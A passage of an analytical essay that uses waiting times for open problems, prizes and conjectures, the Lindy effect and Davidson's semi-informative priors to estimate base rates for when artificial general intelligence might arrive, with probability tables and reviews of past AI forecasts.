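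The same set of problems can thus produce very different waiting times. A researcher who follows every problem from the beginning will find a median wait of about 6 years, while one who starts 50 years later with the problems still open will be studying ones that typically stay open for another two centuries. Such differences in selection could explain much of the gap between short and long waits in the opening table, though nobody has the data to say how much.

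According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom hoped modern techniques would clear away the more obscure Erdős problems and leave a core of difficult ones. If that happens, the yearly solution rate for the remaining problems will drop, but the drop alone won't be evidence that mathematicians or AI systems have got worse at solving problems.

### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. The name comes from a 1964 anecdote about Lindy's, a New York deli, and how long comedians' careers would last. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned it into a law in 1982, and the writer Nassim Taleb later popularised it with examples such as books. On this view, a book that has been in print for forty years should stay in print for another forty.

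In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), Toby Ord distinguishes a broad version of the effect, in which expected remaining life grows with age, from narrower versions in which it equals age. Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule for conjectures is a narrow version.

Taleb sees long survival as a sign that a thing is robust, and thinks some things grow stronger under stress. Ord shows that nothing has to grow stronger. Constant rates are enough, as long as they differ from one item to another or we don't know what they are. If the rate k is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum K, the average chance of lasting to age t is

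S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt)) / (Kt)

For large t this is close to 1/(Kt), and the yearly rate of ending is then close to 1/t, which is almost exactly what Laplace's rule gives for old problems. Ord calls the decline evidential, not causal. We learn from the long record of failure that the problem is probably one of the hard ones, but the problem doesn't change.

The median further wait keeps growing with a problem's age only if some problems have solution rates arbitrarily close to zero. In the example with two kinds of problem, neither has a half-life above 200 years, so the median further wait levels off at 200 years, and a problem open for a thousand years has no worse prospects than one open for a hundred. It is unclear whether real conjectures have such a ceiling. The rate can even be zero, as with the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms can't settle.

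The astrophysicist Richard Gott relied on the Doomsday argument to use a thing's age to forecast how much longer it will last, and Lipton applied the argument to conjectures. It gives a 95 percent chance that a thing's remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its age. Gott tested this on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the predicted range. The prediction also held for 94 percent of 313 world leaders.

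These successes are less impressive than they sound, because the ranges are very wide. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* makes this objection to Gott's 1993 forecast that the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, would last between 3 and 4,800 more years. For P versus NP, which has been open for 55 years, Gott's rule gives a range from about 17 months to 2,100 more years.

Ord accepts part of the objection. If we always guess that a thing will last as long again as it already has, we'll be too high as often as too low, averaged over all the ages at which we might guess. This holds for anything, even people, but it would mean telling a one-year-old to expect one more year of life and a ninety-year-old to expect ninety. Age is a reasonable starting point for a conjecture we know nothing else about, but a good survival curve for similar conjectures, if we had one, should do better.

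### More effort on every problem at once

The solution rate for a list of easy and hard problems falls as the easy ones are solved, but more mathematicians and better tools raise it for all the open problems. These trends can roughly cancel, which may be why a constant rate of 0.59 percent fits Hilbert's list so well over more than a century.

Ord shows that the Lindy effect survives if each item's rate grows as a power of time but disappears if the rate grows exponentially. Exponential growth is plausible for mathematics, where Hisano and Sornette's data suggest 2 percent a year. At that pace, a century of effort equals only 43 years at the current level. Under Ord's assumption of an unknown rate, the chance of solving a 100-year-old problem in the next year is then about 2.3 percent instead of 1 percent. For still older problems, it levels off at about 2 percent.

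That calculation assumes that effort grows steadily and is spread evenly, but neither was true in 2026. The best evidence comes from a list of 68 open Erdős problems that Bloom fixed in August 2026 for the research group Epoch AI, choosing the conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. One of these three, about sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum, dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

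By 29 October, less than three months after Bloom made the list, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A rate of 1 percent a year would have produced about 0.2 solutions in that time, roughly a hundredth of the actual number. Bloom had picked the problems for apparent difficulty, so they should have taken longer than average to solve.

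Many of the 17 solutions came in a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI in October. They are much weaker evidence than 17 separate events would be, because they have a common cause: one company applied one system to a long list of problems. A calculation that assumes independence gave odds of 1 in 30,000 for the two Clay solutions in the autumn of 2026, but they also had a common cause. The usual error bars on a survival curve assume independence too, so they are too narrow whenever a new tool appears. Some problems on Bloom's list overlap even without AI. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and he concedes that one new insight might settle all seven, though he would find that very surprising.

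In September 2026 Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). He worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, and he describes good open problems as "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". If he's right, a burst of solutions like October's will leave fewer and harder problems, and the rate of solutions should then fall unless the tools keep improving. It is too early to tell whether it will fall.

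### How to build a better dataset

The Erdős website shows why a dataset needs a fixed list of problems. At the end of October 2025 it had 1,105 problems, of which 685 were open. By the following August it had 1,217, of which 652 were open, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. The number of open problems fell by only 33, but Bloom added 112 problems in that time. If all of those already had solutions when he added them, 33 problems changed from open to solved in nine months. If none did, 145 changed. That is between 44 and 193 a year, compared with about 67 a year before AI systems contributed much. From these totals, we can't tell whether the rate fell or nearly tripled.

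A list fixed now would take decades to produce results. A researcher could instead use a list fixed decades ago. The Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory that mathematicians have kept up since the 1960s, looks promising because it numbers each problem by the edition in which it first appeared. Tracing what happened to every problem in one early edition would avoid most of the bias towards fame. The sample would still include only problems that specialists in one branch of mathematics found interesting.

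Whoever builds the dataset should record, for each challenge:

- the original wording of the goal, with later versions entered as separate challenges
- every plausible start date, with one rule for choosing between them
- the date when someone first met the terms, or the interval in which that must have happened
- any closing date, and whether the organiser or the difficulty of the goal ended the wait
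- what happened to the goal after a prize expired

Formal statements can settle some disputes about whether a challenge has been solved. For each of the 68 conjectures, Epoch AI accepts only a computer-checked proof or disproof of one exact statement, so nobody has to judge whether a solution is complete. But a formal statement may not capture what the mathematician who posed the problem meant, so Bloom chose or reviewed the statements himself. The method also excludes goals such as a safe driverless car.

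Lists of unsolved challenges need regular checking. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) is a collection of open problems whose compilers use AI agents to help audit each one's status. When they reviewed an earlier version, they removed a problem whose answer was already in the literature and moved four that had been solved in 2026 to a separate set, without reusing the identification numbers. Taking solved problems off the main list is good practice for a test of AI systems, but a dataset of waiting times should keep them there with their dates, because otherwise the list will look harder every year.

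The dataset should also include failed attempts and what they cost. Adamczewski and Bloom call the usual announcements of AI solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely disclose how many problems they tried. Their own report includes the failures. GPT-6 Astra made 172 further attempts on 56 of the conjectures without solving any of them. Two solutions from 68 attempts at up to $300 each cost up to roughly $10,000 per solution. With such records we could calculate solution rates per dollar and per attempt as well as per year, and so distinguish harder problems from neglected ones. Nobody kept these records for older challenges, but the number of people in the field is a usable, though poor, substitute.

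## What these waiting times say about advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any mental work a person can do, has been a public goal of researchers for 70 years. The organisers of the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which most historians treat as the start of AI research, proposed that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". The waiting times for other challenges might give some idea of how much longer AGI will take.

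*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt at such an estimate. It defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can match people at "virtually any cognitive task" for no more than a human worker would cost. By that definition, AGI did not exist in late 2026. AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but none of the six models Epoch tested in November met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

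Davidson asks how likely AGI should seem to someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received one short message a year. The message gives the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used, and the news that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. The resulting probability is only a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence. The report focuses on the chance of AGI by 2036 because Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 that "transformative" AI had a better than 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years.

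### Four reference classes

The method needs a first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of effort, judged before any failures. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes.

Davidson considers the ambitious goals of a scientific field the most informative class, since AI researchers are trying to build AGI and most relevant experts think it feasible. The report lists 11 such goals that were achieved, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76. Because the list contains only successes, Davidson uses a cautious figure of 1/300, which gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving within 100 years of the start of research. An optimistic figure of 1/50 gives it a 50 percent chance within 50 years.

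The examples in Open Philanthropy's shorter summary show how hard it is to measure how long such goals take. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. But nobody had announced the bomb as a goal in 1930, so those 15 years are not comparable to the waiting time for a prize or a conjecture. The summary also counts powered flight from about 1900, which leaves out the many earlier attempts.

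**Other technologies that researchers are now seeking** provide a check on whether the method predicts too many breakthroughs. Suppose scientists are pursuing ten technologies as important as AGI, each with the same prospects. If we expect fewer than one of them to arrive every two decades on average, each has less than a 5 percent chance per decade, which puts the first-trial probability below roughly 1/100. The count of ten is little more than a guess, and Davidson gives the result little weight.

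Davidson counts two times in the past 10,000 years when technology transformed work and society, the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. That suggests a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so Davidson assumes that a transformation is more likely in years when technology advances faster. The estimate for 1957 then rises to between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40, which is 40 to 125 times higher. The assumption is sensible, but it accounts for nearly all of the estimate. Since AGI is only one of the transformations that could happen, the report treats 1 in 130 as an upper limit.

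Bergal estimates that famous conjectures listed on Wikipedia are resolved at a rate of about 1/170 a year. Davidson thinks this reference class has the best data but is the least relevant to AGI, because building AGI probably doesn't resemble proving a theorem.

Davidson weighs the four by judgement rather than by formula, and settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 with a central value of 1/300.

### From a starting chance to a forecast

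Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which implies a 50 percent chance of achieving AGI in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within the first ten. Those probabilities were too high to believe in 1956. Davidson keeps the one imaginary success but raises the imaginary failures from 1 to 299, so the chance is 1/300 in the first year and 1/(300 + n) in the year after n failed years.

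By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance for 2021 was 1/364. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 also fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

because every other number cancels. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2 percent. The same steps with Laplace's rule give 16/81, or 20 percent.

Six of those 16 years, counting 2026, have passed without AGI. The chance of AGI in the ten years from 2027 to 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6 percent, while Laplace's rule gives 10/81, or 12 percent. More generally, if the first-trial probability is 1/m and n years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next k years is k / (m + n + k − 1).

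| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it | AGI in 2021–2036 | AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a scientific field | 1/300 to 1/50 | most | 4.2–12% | 2.6–7.8% |
| Technologies that transform society | below 1/130 | somewhat | below 7.7% | below 4.8% |
| Other technologies now sought | below 1/100 | weakly | below 8.9% | below 5.6% |
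| Famous conjectures | 1/170 | least | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| Laplace's rule, for comparison | 1/2 | – | 20% | 12% |

The probability in the conjecture row is slightly lower than its data imply. At Bergal's constant rate of 1/170 per year, half of conjectures are solved within 117 years. Davidson's method lowers the chance after each year without success, so starting from the same 1/170 gives an even chance only after 169 years. A first-trial probability of 1/118 would match the 117-year half-life and raise the chance for 2021–2036 from 6.4 to 8.1 percent.

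By this arithmetic, decades of failed attempts are limited evidence that AGI is very far away. Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected the work to take centuries should not be surprised by 70 years without success. The same failures lower a very optimistic starting estimate much more. Davidson concludes that the record so far is a reason not to give AGI more than about a 15 percent chance by 2036, but does not justify going below about 5 percent. A forecast of 1 percent requires either a prior belief that AGI is extraordinarily hard or evidence that the method leaves out.

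### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude unit because they give 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation using researchers, and then computing power, instead of years.

A typical research field grows by about 4 percent a year. The number of published AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, so if each 4 percent of growth counts as one trial, AI gets about 2.75 trials a year. The 64 years to 2020 become 176 failed trials, and the 16 years to 2036 become 44 new ones. The chance of success is 44 / (300 + 176 + 44 − 1), or 8.5 percent, close to the 8 percent that Davidson gets with more exact growth rates. This is about twice the calendar-year figure because the number of future trials nearly triples while the 299 imaginary failures stay the same. For 2027 to 2036, this version gives 5.3 percent.

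To count trials by computing power, Davidson needs to know how much extra computing is worth one extra researcher. An OpenAI study found that better algorithms had cut the computing needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition 44-fold in seven years. From this Davidson infers that 5 percent more computing contributes about as much as 1 percent more researchers, so he counts a 20 percent increase in the computing used for the largest training run as one trial. By that measure there were about 223 failed trials between 1956 and 2020, when OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper by 2036 and the largest run costs $1 billion, there will be about 55 more. That gives a 55/577, or 9.5 percent, chance of success by 2036.

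Davidson raises the computing figure to 15 percent using some speculative comparisons to biology. One assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a single training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years, about 10²⁴ operations. Google passed that in 2022 with its language model PaLM, and AGI did not follow. That counts somewhat against the assumption, though the assumption also allowed an even chance that AGI would not have arrived by then.

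The final estimate initially gives 30 percent of the weight to each of the three ways of counting and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. It then shifts weight away from the versions that gave AGI the highest chance of arriving before 2020. The result is an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. Davidson's low and high choices give 1 and 18 percent for 2036, and 5 and 35 percent for 2100. AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, and the report's adjustment for that case lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent.

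That figure uses 2021 forecasts for spending and computing, which were too low. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million in 2036, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. If the computing used in the largest run has tripled every year since 2020 and keeps doing so until 2036, there would be about six trials a year, and the chance for 2027 to 2036 would be 60/618, or about 10 percent.

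AI agents have also made it unclear who counts as a researcher. OpenAI used about 10,000 of them to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If each agent counts, research effort is growing far faster than 11 percent a year. Nobody has a good way to convert agent-hours into researcher-years.

### Whether the choice of class decides the answer

Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability differs from one to another, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argued that it affects every account of probability, including those based on degrees of belief. In his view, the basic quantity is always a probability given something else, so "the chance of AGI by 2036" has no value until someone says what they are comparing AGI with.

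Hájek and Jeremy Strasser jointly reviewed Davidson's report. The reviewers proposed several other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead cheaply into gold, and the time from an idea to its realisation, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Most of these would probably give much lower chances of AGI. Davidson answers comparisons with alchemy by arguing that experts consider AGI feasible, that human beings show general intelligence to be possible, and that the effort is growing quickly. Those are good reasons to reject the most pessimistic classes, but they don't establish which class is right.

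Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer of the method, notes that the choice of classes greatly affects the conclusions. We test this with the waiting times of the challenges described earlier. In the table, we convert each median wait into a first-trial probability and apply Davidson's formula to the years 2027 to 2036. One column starts the clock in 1956, and the other at the end of 2015, when OpenAI's founders announced the company, on the view that nobody made a serious attempt at AGI before then.

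| What AGI is compared with | Median wait | Chance, clock from 1956 | Chance, clock from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks and contests since 2016 | 1.6 years | 12% | 44% |
| Famous prizes for a single goal | 18 years | 10% | 26% |
| Dated US government targets | 26 years | 9% | 21% |
| Reddy's AI goals of 1988 | 35 years | 9% | 18% |
| Davidson's 11 scientific goals | 75 years | 6% | 10% |
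| Conjectures, Bergal's half-life | 117 years | 5% | 7% |
| Davidson's central estimate | 299 years | 3% | 3% |

If the clock starts in 1956, the chances range only from 3 to 12 percent across the classes, even though their median waits differ by a factor of nearly 200. The range is narrow because 70 years of failure rule out the view that AGI is as easy as a benchmark. With the late start, the same classes give chances from 3 to 44 percent. The start date can therefore matter as much as the choice of class for AGI, whereas it made a difference of a year or two for DARPA's desert race.

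The benchmark row is the least suitable for estimating the wait for AGI, since benchmarks are short-range goals. Reddy's list seems the closest match, because an AI researcher wrote it in advance and it includes goals that nobody has reached. It has only six goals, though, and each was much narrower than AGI, so the wait for AGI should be longer. Counting that wait from the 1950s or 1960s also seems fairer than starting later, because researchers were already trying to build general intelligence then, even if their computers had no chance of supporting it. A fair base rate for AGI arriving in the next ten years is probably between 3 and 10 percent.

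Davidson's defence is that several weak comparisons, honestly weighted, are better than none. That seems right as long as nobody treats the result as precise. The report gives two significant figures but says that only the first is meaningful.

### Where the finish line is

People dispute when a challenge was solved even for prizes with written rules. The longitude reward took 21 to 59 years, depending on which event counts as the finish. AGI has no rules or judges. Davidson's definition depends on the words "virtually any", and people could reasonably disagree by many years about when a system meets it.

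AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people. The median answer was 23 years away for doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 92 years away for fully automating every occupation. These sound almost the same, so either the researchers saw a real difference, for example that some jobs involve physical work or that people want other people to do them, or most of them had not thought about it much.

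Davidson admits that the method can't account for small changes in the definition of AGI, because rough judgements about "ambitious" or "transformative" technology would be the same for a slightly easier or harder goal. This weakness matters more now than it did in 2021, because AI systems are far ahead of people at some cognitive tasks and behind them at others, such as judging whether their own results mean anything. If AGI must be able to do virtually every cognitive task, its arrival depends on the tasks that take AI longest to master. If it only has to do most economically useful work, it might arrive several years earlier.

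A forecaster can deal with this by naming a test and sticking to it, as in the Mathematical Olympiad challenge. Even then, the strict terms and the obvious spirit of the goal can be met on different dates.

### Whether research is a series of trials

The formula treats each year as a separate trial with the same unknown chance of success. But research results build on earlier ones, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957 by luck. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the result "useless", objecting that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and that AGI may come in degrees.

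Davidson replies by comparing the results of more realistic models. In one, AGI requires several separate achievements, each of unknown difficulty, so the chance of success is almost zero in the first years and rises for several decades. Davidson adjusts all the models to give a 25 percent chance within the first century. The chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is then 4.2 percent with one achievement, 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with 100. A version in which the steps must come in order gives similar answers after about 50 years. These results suggest that the assumption of independent trials matters much less than the first-trial probability.

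The models agree because they use only the fact that AGI is unfinished, so only one step might remain. If we knew that several independent steps remained, the forecast would be much lower. Davidson shows this with an optimistic version in which each unsolved step has a 20 percent chance of being solved by 2036, as under Laplace's rule. The chance of completing them all by then is 4 percent with two steps left and 0.8 percent with three.

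Dividing AGI into many steps and multiplying their chances can mislead too, because the steps are unlikely to be independent. One method, training language models at enormous scale, has produced most of the recent progress in translation, mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. Forecasters who treat many such steps as independent will get a number close to zero almost regardless of the true probability.

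The computer scientist Joe Halpern, another reviewer, thought the report should pay more attention to changes over time. If AGI takes three breakthroughs, for example, the estimate should change after each one. He also noted that a government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed about to succeed. Halpern called the report "the most serious attempt to estimate when AGI will be developed" that he had seen, but said he would not bet money on its conclusions.

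Halpern's main complaint was about using a single probability. We would give a coin we know to be fair a 50 percent chance of heads, and might give the same figure to a coin we know nothing about, though we would be much more confident in the first figure. He would keep a set of forecasts, each with a weight, and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret.

The published exchange includes an example in which this matters. Five forecasts have equal weight, and only one expects AGI soon. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Investing is worth 3/5 on average, so someone who maximises the average should not invest. But someone who invests needlessly loses only 1, while someone who wrongly fails to invest loses 2, so Halpern's rule favours investing. Base rates can justify preparing even when they are too weak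 to support a firm forecast.

The economist Robin Hanson opens *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) with a complaint about presentation. He writes that ideal mathematical papers state their assumptions at the start, while others scatter them so that readers have to search for them. The published version of the report has an executive summary with a table of inputs, so readers can see most of the choices at once. They can also try different inputs in an online tool.

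### How AI forecasts have fared

Forecasts based on observed AI progress have a mixed record, and the direction of their errors has changed. People who object to base rates often propose using such forecasts instead.

Some early AI researchers were much too optimistic. Simon and Newell expected a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took nearly 40. Some later researchers were too pessimistic. Hanson asked experts in various branches of AI how far their own field had come towards human ability in the past 20 years, and extrapolated to a wait of about three centuries. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy, estimated 5 percent for her area, which at a steady pace means 400 years from start to finish. Critics point out that current models can solve most of the letter-string puzzles Mitchell's work had used to test analogy. The experts may have judged past progress correctly and still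 been wrong about the future because the pace changed.

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 scorecard is the most recent and the most one-sided. He compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and the superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events, were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted a score of only 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and the best models had reached 94 percent by September.

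Superforecasters tend to start from base rates, so their missed forecasts are evidence that base rates have been a poor guide to AI in the short run. The evidence is weaker than the number of misses suggests, because benchmark scores and company revenue rose together in one boom, which makes the misses closer to one surprise than to dozens. The test also covered only eighteen months, in which a forecaster who always predicted faster progress would have looked skilled. None of the questions were about AGI, and models that beat every forecast on FrontierMath still failed Epoch's trials of ordinary research work.

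### What weight to give the base rate

People who forecast advanced AI differ mostly in how much they rely on the past. The forecasts below don't all refer to the same goal, so their dates are only loosely comparable.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2021 | AGI: 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 | base rates and the growth of research |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | transformative AI: over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 | several methods, with base rates as one |
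| AI researchers, median | 2023 | even chance in 23 or 92 years | personal judgement |
| Hanson | 2010s | human-level AI in about three centuries | experts' estimates of past progress |
| Anson Ho, Epoch | February 2026 | AI agents able to do three of Epoch's own tasks by about 2030 | trials of current models |

Karnofsky's figures come from *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique of his forecast. Karnofsky drew on both Davidson's report and a study by Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy researcher. Cotra estimated how much computing power an advanced system would need and when someone could afford it. Davidson describes Cotra's probabilities as slightly higher than his report's.

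Davidson warns that the report's near-term base-rate figures ignore how far AI systems at the time were from AGI, and suggests that readers who can rule out AGI in the next few years should do so. Considering what existing systems can do lowered the forecast in 2021, but by late 2026 it raises most people's forecasts.

The table shows how strong the evidence of recent years must be to justify a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2036. For each starting chance, it gives how many times more likely that evidence must be if AGI is coming in that period than if it isn't.

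| Starting chance for 2027–2036 | How the calculation counts trials | How much likelier the evidence must be |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | calendar years | 37 times |
| 5.3% | growth in researchers | 18 times |
| 10% | growth in computing power, if it triples yearly | 9 times |
| 12% | Laplace's rule | 7 times |

Evidence that strong is common in everyday life, but single achievements in AI have rarely provided it. Programs learned to play champion chess and resolve Winograd's pronouns, which many people once thought would require general intelligence, and AGI did not follow. The proofs of 2026 could be another such case, since mathematics lets a model check its own work and few other tasks do. The breadth of the improvement is harder to explain away. Within about two years, the same general-purpose models improved at mathematics, programming, scientific questions and unfamiliar games. If AGI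 were still many decades off, we would expect fewer of these to improve together. Raising the odds by a factor of 9 on that basis seems defensible, while 37 looks like a stretch. An even chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore compatible with taking base rates seriously, provided one accepts the higher starting probabilities.

Sceptics can reasonably put more weight on the older record, because several of the challenges stalled after a promising start. After DARPA's desert race, the public waited another 15 years for a driverless taxi because the cars still failed in rare cases. If the tasks that AI still does badly are similarly slow to solve, AGI could take decades even though the easier parts were solved quickly.

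The counterargument is that AI systems now do part of the research themselves, which was not true of any earlier challenge. Driverless cars improved only as fast as engineers could test-drive them and study what went wrong. A model that writes code, runs experiments and checks proofs might find faults in its successors much faster. So far the evidence for this is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. In Epoch's trials, the models were weakest at open-ended research.
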